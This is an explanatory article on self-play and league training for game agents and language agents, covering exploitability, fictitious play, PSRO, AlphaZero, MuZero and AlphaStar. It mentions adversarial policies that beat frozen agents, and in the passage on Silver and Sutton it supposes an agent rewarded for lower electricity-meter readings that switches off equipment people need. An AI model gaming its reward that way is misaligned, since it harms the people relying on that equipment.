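# Self-play and population training as a route to robust strategic skill in language agents

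## Self-play, populations of opponents, and what robust play means

In self-play, a computer program learns by competing against current or past copies of itself, while in population training it competes against a maintained pool of different opponents. Both are forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. The laboratory DeepMind used self-play alone to train AlphaZero to superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, and trained AlphaStar against a league of opponents to reach Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II. Since 2024, researchers have applied the same methods to language models in negotiation, text games, safety training and debate.

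Self-play is attractive because the model's opponent is a copy of itself, which improves at the same rate as the model. Training examples written by people are slow to produce and do not get harder as the model improves. But a program trained only against versions of itself may have weaknesses that none of them exploit, and a determined opponent can search for them. Play is robust to the extent that it holds up against such an opponent, and game theory defines this precisely.

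### What a training game consists of

An agent's policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A language agent is a language model that acts over several turns, through messages or moves, to reach a goal. The agent receives a numerical reward, often only when the game ends, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

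Any training game needs a simulator, a verifier and opponents. The simulator computes what happens after each action, so the agent can play many games. The verifier scores the outcome, and can be a set of game rules, a program, a classifier or a judge. In chess, one short program serves as both, since it moves the pieces and recognises checkmate. In a negotiation, it is simple to pass messages between two models, but a program can score the deal only if somebody has written down what each item is worth to each side. In a debate on a disputed question, no rule or program can determine the winner, so researchers use a judge model, which is a language model that serves as the verifier.

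Self-play supplies only the opponents. MacQueen and Wright (2023) point out in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that it can generate unlimited training data. But it requires an existing simulator, and all the data come from games the agent plays against versions of itself.

For a language model, the policy is the model itself. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, or plays several games from the same start, and the verifier scores each one. The training program subtracts a baseline, often the group's average score, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average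 answers less probable. If one answer in four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer's update is weighted by +0.75 and each wrong answer's by −0.25. The training program never shows the model a correct answer, so the model has to produce one by chance before training can reinforce it.

Researchers call a reward "verifiable" when a program can compute it by a fixed rule, such as whether the final number matches the known solution, the code passes its tests, or the board shows a win. The alternative is a learned score, from a judge model or a classifier trained on human ratings, and training can push a model towards whatever that score overrates. Fixed rules also have gaps, since bad code can pass weak tests. A win under a game's written rules is a verifiable reward, but how much skill it demonstrates depends on how strong the opponent was.

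### Rock-paper-scissors, with numbers

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The best response to an opponent's strategy is the one that scores highest against it. If the opponent always chooses rock, the best response is paper, which scores 1 per game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each move with probability one third.

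Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent trains by best-responding to its latest copy, and the first version always plays rock. The second version plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, so a chart of those results shows unbroken progress even though the fourth version is identical to the first. The cause is non-transitivity, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no single ranking holds. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on an unstated assumption that a version which beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones.

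Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game between trained agents splits into a transitive part, in which a single rating for each agent determines the result, and a cyclic part like rock-paper-scissors. Self-play works well when the transitive part dominates, because it keeps the opponent close to the learner's own level, and a far weaker opponent gives almost no learning signal. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. In two resource-allocation games with strong cycles, the researchers found that methods that maintain a population of agents greatly outperformed plain self-play.

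An old remedy for the cycle is fictitious play, in which each new version plays the best response to the average of all past versions. Suppose the agent starts from rock again and keeps its current move whenever two moves tie. It then plays paper three times, scissors six times and rock nine times, and the runs keep getting longer. The average over all versions changes as follows.

| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | What the best counter-move wins per game |
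|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 901 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The shares approach one third each. Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, cites this result and warns anyone who trains agents this way that only the average converges. Version 901 in the table still plays rock every time, so paper always beats it.

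Learning rules that change the policy gradually have the same problem. Garrido-Merchán tested one that shifts probability towards better-scoring moves, using rock-paper-scissors self-play that started close to equilibrium. After two thousand steps, the first player's probability of playing rock had drifted from 0.40 to 0.14, and the pair of policies was much further from the equilibrium of one third for each move. A developer who tracked only the win rate against the current opponent would have missed this, because the win rate stays flat as the two policies rotate together. Some later algorithms add a look-ahead or a regularising term that makes the last version of the policy converge as well, but a single network that trains against itself without either of these, and without averaging, has no such guarantee.

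Past versions in a pool can also be weighted unequally. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives avoiding overfitting as the usual reason for training against several versions. Policy-space response oracles is a more deliberate scheme, which Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) describe in three steps in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. First, a solver uses the table of results between all members of the pool to choose a mixture of them, such as the table's Nash equilibrium. The trainer then produces a new policy that best-responds to that mixture. Finally, the new policy joins the pool, and the table grows by a row.

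Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, apply an exact version of this scheme to rock-paper-scissors. The pool begins with rock and gains paper. The equilibrium between those two is all paper, so the next member is scissors, and the equilibrium among the three is one third each. The scheme reaches this equilibrium with three members, which fictitious play had not quite done in 901 versions. However, it requires filling in and solving the table every round. A league, in the sense of *ApproxED* (2023), also includes agents that train only to find weaknesses in others.

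### Exploitability and the minimax guarantee

The last column of the table above has a name. Exploitability is the amount that a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy, compared with the value of the game under perfect play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from this quantity for a single strategy π:

exploitability(π) = V − min over σ of v(π, σ)

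Here v(π, σ) is the average score of strategy π against an opponent strategy σ, and V is the average score when both sides play perfectly, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper beats rock (+0.50), ties with paper and loses to scissors (−0.25), for an average gain of 0.25 a game. Always playing rock would gain the opponent 0 and always playing scissors would lose 0.25, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. For a pair of strategies, Timbers and colleagues average the two players' exploitability, which is again 0.25 if both use this mix. A player who chooses each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

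By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy with zero exploitability, and max_π min_σ v(π, σ) = min_σ max_π v(π, σ) = V. Any equilibrium strategy in such a game secures at least V against every opponent, even one who knows its probabilities in advance. An agent that reaches equilibrium through self-play therefore has this guarantee even if it has never played anyone else.

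The equilibrium guarantee is also modest. Against somebody who always plays rock, choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability averages zero, while always playing paper would win a point every game. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Securing Equal Share* that equilibrium agents still often outperform people, because people stray so far from equilibrium in complicated games.

The guarantee fails when players have shared interests. MacQueen and Wright give a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. One self-play run settles on *a*, while another that differs only in its random start settles on *b*. Each resulting agent always earns 1 with a copy of itself, but the two agents earn 0 when paired with each other.

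It also fails with a third player, even when the game remains zero-sum. In the majority game that Ge and colleagues use, three players each choose 0 or 1. If all agree, everyone scores 0; otherwise the two in the majority gain ½ each and the odd one out loses 1. "Everyone plays 0" is a Nash equilibrium, and so is "everyone plays 1". An agent that learned the first and plays against two opponents who learned the second loses 1 in every game, although all three play equilibrium strategies. Choosing by coin toss only halves the agent's average loss. More self-play cannot help, because the agent's own games contain no information about which convention the strangers follow.

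How much this matters in practice is less clear. Self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker without a theoretical guarantee, and MacQueen and Wright partly explain why. They prove that a weaker form of the guarantee holds when a many-player game is close to a set of separate two-player constant-sum games and an equilibrium of the whole game is nearly an equilibrium in each pair. Their experiments on Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, suggest that self-play there reaches a region that meets these conditions. Many uses of language agents have no such structure. Zero-sum games are rare outside recreational play, as *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) stresses, and Garrido-Merchán classes contract negotiation between two language models as a game with partly shared interests, whose strategy space nobody has yet characterised.

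### Three tests of strength

Researchers use quite different kinds of evidence to claim that an agent is strong. The easiest to get is that the agent beats its own earlier copies. The rock-paper-scissors agent that cycles through the three moves without improving passes this test perfectly, so a rising win rate against past versions is weak evidence of strength unless the game is close to transitive.

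Beating a fixed outside opponent, such as a human champion or an established program, is better evidence because the opponent did not come from the same training run. But it still tests the agent against only one opponent. Timbers and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent on Leduc poker, and it lost 0.72 a game to a much stronger program. That result understated the agent's weakness. An opponent trained specifically against the agent won about 2.2 a game, averaged over the two seats, and an exact calculation showed that the agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random. Match results can also mislead about which player is better, just as someone who has seen only rock and paper played will conclude that paper is the stronger move.

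The most severe test uses an adaptive adversary, an opponent trained or tuned specifically against the finished agent. The tester freezes the agent, so that it becomes a fixed part of the environment, and then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that beats it. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) applied this test to agents that self-play had trained for simulated robotics contests. The adversaries won by confusing their victims, without becoming generally good at the contests. When the researchers retrained a victim against its adversary, repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat it. This does not contradict the minimax theorem, whose guarantee holds only at equilibrium. An agent that loses ground to such an opponent cannot have been at equilibrium, so self-play had stopped before reaching it. As a remedy, the researchers suggested a form of population training that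 keeps adding new agents and trains for long stretches against each fixed opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) applied the attack to Go under the name "victim-play".

A trained adversary can reveal a real weakness, but it gives only a lower bound on exploitability because a better attacker may succeed where it fails. Nobody can calculate the exact value in large games, since the calculation would have to cover the whole game, and two-player no-limit poker has around 10^160 decision points. Exploitability can also be too harsh a measure. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play and a program that resigns on move one are both maximally exploitable. They propose distinguishing such agents by how much training the attacker needed.

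## AlphaZero: learning board games from self-play alone

DeepMind built AlphaGo, its first champion-level Go program, by training a network to predict human experts' moves and then refining it through self-play. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned without human games. Two months later, AlphaZero applied almost the same algorithm to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

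### One round of training

The network takes a board position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The first, p, gives a probability for every possible move. Go has 362 possible moves, one for each of the board's 361 points and one for passing. The second, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is. The network's weights start out random, so neither output is useful before training.

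Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move during training. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree, always taking the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached by playing move a in position s. P(s, a) is the network's probability for that move, N(s, a) is the number of times simulations have taken it, N(s) is the total count for all moves from s, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves with a high network probability and few visits. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes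 the resulting value, v, in the averages of the moves that led there. If the simulation reaches the end of the game, the program uses the true result instead of v. After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, and chooses its move from them.

Suppose there are only two moves, and the network gives 70% to A and 30% to B. The positions after A average −0.2, because the opponent has a strong reply, while those after B average +0.3. Using the formula with c set to 1, the search runs about 38 of the 800 simulations through A and the rest through B, which changes the split between A and B from 70/30 to roughly 5/95.

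The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Some random noise in the probabilities at the top of the tree gives every legal move a chance of a trial. The program stores each position with its search probabilities and the final result, and training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

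l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those of the search. In the example, this term starts at 1.16 and would fall to 0.20 if the network learned to give probabilities of 5% and 95% without the search. The last term penalises large weights, which limits overfitting. The updated network then guides the search in the next games.

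In AlphaGo Zero, a new network generated self-play games only after it had won more than 55% of a 400-game test against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped the test and always generated games with its latest weights. Neither program kept a pool of older opponents.

### Why the search gives a better target

The network produces its move probabilities from a single evaluation of the position. The search plays out moves under the exact rules and evaluates hundreds of the resulting positions. It averages these evaluations, so individual errors tend to cancel. Silver and colleagues therefore describe the search as a "policy improvement operator", meaning that it takes a policy and returns a stronger one. Training makes the network imitate the stronger policy, so the next search starts from better move probabilities and finds stronger moves with the same number of simulations.

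A network that learned only from its own searches could reinforce its own mistakes, since the search relies on the network's value estimate v. The true results of games help prevent this. Near the end of a game, many simulations reach finished positions that the rules score exactly, so the network can learn reliable values there first. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then use those values, and the estimates become accurate for earlier and earlier positions.

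Even after full training, AlphaGo Zero played far better with search than without it. The program rated 5,185 Elo with search, while its network alone rated 3,055. A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about 75% of games, so taken literally, this gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet by imitating its searches, the network had learned much of what they found. Even without search, it rated close to the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which rated 3,144 with a search spread over 176 graphics processors.

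At every turn, AlphaZero gets an improved set of probabilities for the possible moves, including those it did not play. This is a much richer training signal than a single score for a whole game, which is often all that a language model gets.

### Match results

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) gave the first AlphaZero results, and *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reported longer matches. Stockfish was a champion chess program and Elmo a champion shogi program. AlphaGo Master was a version of AlphaGo that used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

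| Program | Opponent | Result | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | AlphaGo Lee (the version that beat Lee Sedol) | 100 wins, 0 losses | 3 days, 4.9 million games |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses | 40 days, 29 million games |
| AlphaZero, 2017, chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 9 hours, 44 million games |
| AlphaZero, 2017, shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 12 hours, 24 million games |
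| AlphaZero, 2017, Go | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses | 34 hours, 21 million games |
| AlphaZero, 2018, chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, 2018, shogi | Elmo | won 91.2% of games | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, 2018, Go | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games | 13 days |

The short training times required a lot of hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) and used 64 more (16 in the 2018 version) to update the network. Nine hours of generating games on 5,000 chips is equivalent to about five years on one chip. In the matches, AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs.

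The first chess match was not a fully convincing test. Each side had one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions, and it had only one gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions. The 2018 match allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move and gave Stockfish the same number of processor cores as in its championship. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to about 57%, still a clear win over 1,000 games. It also won matches that began from common human openings, and matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book.

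Training on human games produced a weaker Go player than self-play did. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn.

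AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, without the oscillation that occurs in rock-paper-scissors self-play. But a smooth curve does not show that training reached the equilibrium that the minimax guarantee requires, and none of these matches used an adaptive adversary. Researchers later trained such adversaries against similar Go programs, and the adversaries won.

### What people still supplied

"Without human knowledge" in the 2017 title means without human games or strategic advice. The researchers gave AlphaGo Zero code that implemented the rules perfectly. Both search and self-play used this code to list the legal moves, compute the position after each move, and score finished games, so it served as both simulator and verifier. The researchers also matched the network's structure to the board's grid and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value.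 AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, because chess and shogi lack it.

Even in Go, the researchers had to choose the verifier carefully. Human scoring systems are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory, and early self-play games can stop at any point. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final board, although its evaluation matches used Chinese rules. The researchers also capped game length, at 722 moves in Go, and AlphaZero counted chess and shogi games that exceeded the limit as draws.

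### MuZero: learning the model used for planning

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, which replaces the rules in AlphaZero's search with three learned functions. The first converts the observed board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and gives the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. The search runs entirely on hidden states.

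Each training example consists of a position from a recorded game and the next five moves played. All three functions are adjusted together so that the predictions at each step better match the search probabilities, the eventual result and, in video games, the points scored. The hidden state only has to support good predictions, so it need not contain enough information to redraw the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for the previous best program. On this scale, 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. In Go, the learned model was accurate enough that playing strength kept improving with searches a hundred times longer than those in training. On Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

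The Atari experiments also tested how much MuZero benefits from training on the results of its search. The researchers replaced its training objective with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly from play, without any search. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, with the same network size and amount of training, this version learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score.

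MuZero can plan without being given the rules, but it still needs a simulator to play in and a verifier to score the outcome. Each move it chooses is played in the real game, which returns the next position, the legal moves and the result. Without a fast simulator, the amount of play required becomes a serious obstacle. The main version used 20 billion frames per Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A version that repeatedly reanalysed old games needed 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median human-normalised score of 731%.

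### The properties of board games that make this work

Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which both players can see the whole position. The search must start from a known position, which a poker player does not have because the opponent's cards are hidden. Schrittwieser and colleagues also leave out games with hidden information, and their learned model allows only one possible result for each move.

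The search also depends on returning to the same position hundreds of times per turn to try different moves and follow their consequences. A negotiator cannot withdraw an offer and see how the same person would have responded to a different one. The moves must also be few enough to list. AlphaZero's chess network covers 4,672 possible moves, while a language agent's next message could be almost any text.

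Finally, the games end with a result that a fixed rule can compute. In Go, one side wins even when both play at random, so even the first games provide a result to learn from. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* lacks this early signal because it awards points only after a long series of correct actions. MuZero scored zero on it, compared with 4,753 for the human tester.

### Silver and Sutton's case for going further

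David Silver, who led much of this work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from experience can take AI well beyond games. They reason that human data cannot keep improving a system indefinitely, and that a stronger agent needs data that improves along with it. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes their prediction that data from experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems."

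They expect agents to change in four ways. Agents will learn from long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and will observe and act on their surroundings through more than dialogue with people. Their rewards will come from the measured consequences of their actions instead of a person's advance judgement of whether an action is good. Agents will also plan in ways that do not simply copy human reasoning.

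The argument is strongest on the limits of human data, since AlphaGo Zero did overtake the programs that learned from experts. It is weaker on where the rewards will come from. According to *AI has grown beyond human knowledge, says Google's DeepMind unit*, Silver and Sutton answer that the world is full of signals that can serve as rewards. An electricity meter could be used to reward an agent for saving power. But while checkmate is exactly what a chess player wants, a lower meter reading could also come from switching off equipment that people need.

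According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, they date the new era from AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by interacting with a formal proving system. The proving system checks each step of a proof by fixed rules. Their leading example is therefore good evidence that the approach extends to mathematics, but it doesn't show that the approach works without an exact verifier, which AlphaZero also had.

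Silver left DeepMind around the start of 2026 to pursue this programme at his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes the company's aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge." By late April the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, without an established product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). In September, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reported that it had hired veterans of DeepMind and other firms and intended to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. The Decoder describes world models, simulations with which an agent predicts the consequences of its actions, as central to Silver's plan. A world model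 can replace the simulator during planning, as MuZero's learned model did, but somebody still has to specify which predicted outcomes count as success.

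## AlphaStar: training against a league of opponents

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. It lacks several properties that AlphaZero's search relied on. Players see only the enemy units that their own units can see, both sides act at once, and a player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step. A typical game lasts ten minutes and includes thousands of actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play without search. The game's software moved the units and declared the winner, so DeepMind had an exact simulator and verifier. The harder problem was finding opponents that would keep AlphaStar improving.

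### Why self-play cycles in StarCraft II

Every type of unit in StarCraft II has strengths and weaknesses against others. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about the paper, illustrates this with the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal, which counter one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play rewards an agent for switching to whichever army beats the one its latest copy builds. The agent then stops practising with and against the old army, so it may start losing to an earlier version of itself again, which DeepMind calls forgetting.

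Reinforcement learning also favours whichever strategy is quickest to improve. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it uses them badly at first and loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. It would have to produce thousands of suitable actions in a row by chance to discover that aircraft are worth building. Fictitious play reduces forgetting by keeping old opponents, but DeepMind found that it did not produce strong agents in StarCraft II.

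### Human replays as a starting point

AlphaStar began by imitating human players. DeepMind trained a network to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, the network played better than 84% of ranked players.

Human games continued to influence training after this. Each agent received a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In some games, the main agents also earned extra reward for following a build order from a human game, meaning the first 20 buildings and units the player made.

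In a smaller experiment with one map and one of the game's three races, the researchers measured how much each use of human data contributed. On an Elo scale where a program that never acts scores 0, training without human data reached 149 and imitation alone reached 936. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation network but used no other human data reached 1,020. Adding the penalty raised this to 1,400, and adding the build orders raised it to 1,540. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning appeared only when training kept the agent close to human play, whereas AlphaZero used no human games.

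During training, AlphaStar's value network, which predicts who will win, also received the opponent's observations. Against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained with this extra information won 82% of their games, compared with 22% without it. These observations are easy to obtain when both players are programs in the same simulator, but a human opponent's private information is rarely available.

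### Three kinds of agent

The league trained twelve agents at a time, regularly saving frozen copies of them and keeping the copies as opponents. The agents were of three kinds, which differed in whom they played, when they added a frozen copy, and whether they then restarted from the imitation network.

| Agent | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents (3, one per race) | 50% all frozen players, 35% current main agents, 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
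| Main exploiters (3) | Current main agents, with some games against older copies while the exploiter wins under 20% | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
| League exploiters (6) | All frozen players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance |

If a main agent defends poorly against early air attacks, a main exploiter can learn to win with them, even if it plays badly in every other situation. A frozen copy of the exploiter then joins the league, and the main agent has to learn a defence because it keeps meeting that copy. The exploiter restarts from human-like play and may find a different weakness. League exploiters instead look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

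DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws in their game. Training every agent to win as often as possible against everyone would not produce such partners, because a narrow strategy that beats only the main agent would score badly.

### Matchmaking that favours difficult opponents

Fictitious play chooses among past opponents with equal probability, so it spends many games on players that the agent already beats nearly every time. Vinyals and colleagues replaced this with prioritised fictitious self-play. Agent A meets opponent B with probability

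P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C), where f(x) = (1 − x)^p

Here x_B is A's estimated chance of beating B, and the sum covers every candidate opponent C. The exponent p is positive, and larger values give more games to the hardest opponents. An opponent that A always beats has a weight of zero.

Suppose A beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 1, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4, so the hardest opponent gets 0.8/1.4, or 57%, of the games.

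| A's chance of winning | Equal probability | p = 1 | p = 2 | f(x) = x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The last column shows an alternative rule that favours opponents near the agent's own level. AlphaStar used it for main exploiters and struggling main agents, because an agent learns little from opponents it almost never beats.

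Prioritising matters most when a single rare strategy defeats the agent. In a league of 100 players, an agent might beat 99 of them 90% of the time and always lose to the other one. If every opponent is equally likely to be chosen, that one appears in 1% of games, and the agent can ignore it and still win 89% overall. With p = 2, it appears in about half of all games. The rule therefore pushes the agent to do well against its hardest opponent, as the minimax guarantee requires, instead of on average. However, the hardest opponent in the league may be much weaker than the hardest possible opponent.

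### Compute and ranking

Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips, with 16,000 games running in parallel. Together, the agents used about 46 years of chip time. By the end, the league contained almost 900 players.

DeepMind then entered the three main agents on Battle.net, the game's official server. A professional player had approved limits on AlphaStar's speed and view of the map, including a maximum of 22 actions in any five seconds. In its final evaluation, AlphaStar played 30 games with each race and won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. It reached Grandmaster, the server's highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active European players.

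### What happened when DeepMind changed the league

In the smaller experimental set-up, the researchers also compared matchmaking rules and tested the league without the exploiters. They measured forgetting as well as Elo. For each agent, they found the past version that did best against it and recorded the agent's win rate against that version, averaged over training.

| Training method | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
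|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play with equal probabilities | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 | not reported |
| The same, with both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | not reported |

Agents trained by self-play alone reached almost as high an Elo rating as those trained with the half-and-half mixture, but at a typical point in training, some earlier version beat them in more than half their games. Agents trained only against past versions forgot less but improved much more slowly.

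Adding both kinds of exploiter raised Elo by 284 points. The researchers also compared whole leagues, using the best mixture of players from each, and the score rose from 6% without exploiters to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both. These results support using exploiters, although the Elo test may overstate their benefit. Its opponents included league exploiters from the full training run, so agents that had trained with exploiters were more likely to have met similar strategies.

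The researchers searched the full league for cycles of three Protoss players, in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, which explains part of the gap, but newer main agents also consistently beat older ones. The league seems to have confined most of the cycling to the exploiters.

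### Policy-space response oracles, the general algorithm

AlphaStar's designers chose its matchmaking percentages and restart rules by hand. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) had already described a more general scheme called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). In PSRO, each new policy trains against a mixture of the existing ones. A solver computes this mixture from a payoff table, which records how the policies score against one another. The choice of mixture determines which algorithm results. Equal weights on all past policies give fictitious play, while all the weight on the latest frozen policy gives the version of rock-paper-scissors training that cycles forever. A Nash equilibrium of the payoff table gives an older algorithm called double oracle. Unlike these algorithms, the league trains several agents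 at once against different mixtures. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate the new policies.

Lanctot and colleagues wanted to reduce overfitting to particular opponents, which they measured by training pairs of agents to play laser tag on a small grid. They repeated the training with different random seeds and paired agents from different runs. Agents that had learned together scored 30.4 points between them, but agents from different runs scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On a larger map where agents could see less of their surroundings, the loss was 72%. With a parallel approximation of PSRO, the losses fell to 5.5% and 15%.

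An agent that wins more against known opponents can still be easier for a new one to exploit. In Leduc poker, PSRO, whose policies had trained specifically to take advantage of flaws in others, earned more against a fixed set of programs, but a neural-network version of fictitious play ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that fictitious play learned a more accurate average strategy for situations late in a hand, whereas PSRO only mixes whole policies.

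The method also requires a lot of computation. Each new policy may have to relearn basic skills, and a league of 900 players has about 400,000 possible pairings. Vinyals and colleagues used around 130 million full games between agents for their analysis of the league alone, and only a fast simulator could run that many.

### The spinning top and the size of the population

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) try to explain why populations help and how large they must be. They picture all of a game's strategies arranged vertically by skill, with the width at each height representing how many of them beat one another in cycles. They hypothesize that games people enjoy playing are shaped like a spinning top, with few ways to play extremely well, few ways to lose to everyone, and a huge variety of styles in between.

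"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that cycles among strategies of intermediate skill can be extremely long. Suppose each player can make enough free choices to send n bits while both players can still win or lose. A strategy can use its early moves to signal an identification number, read the opponent's number from the opponent's moves, and then win or lose deliberately according to a fixed table. Any pattern of wins and losses among 2^n strategies is therefore possible, including one giant cycle. This gives cycles of 47 strategies in tic-tac-toe and at least 2^1000 in Go. Free-text messages would also leave plenty of room for such codes. People are unlikely to play this way, so although the proof establishes that the cycles exist, we can't tell from it how often training runs into them.

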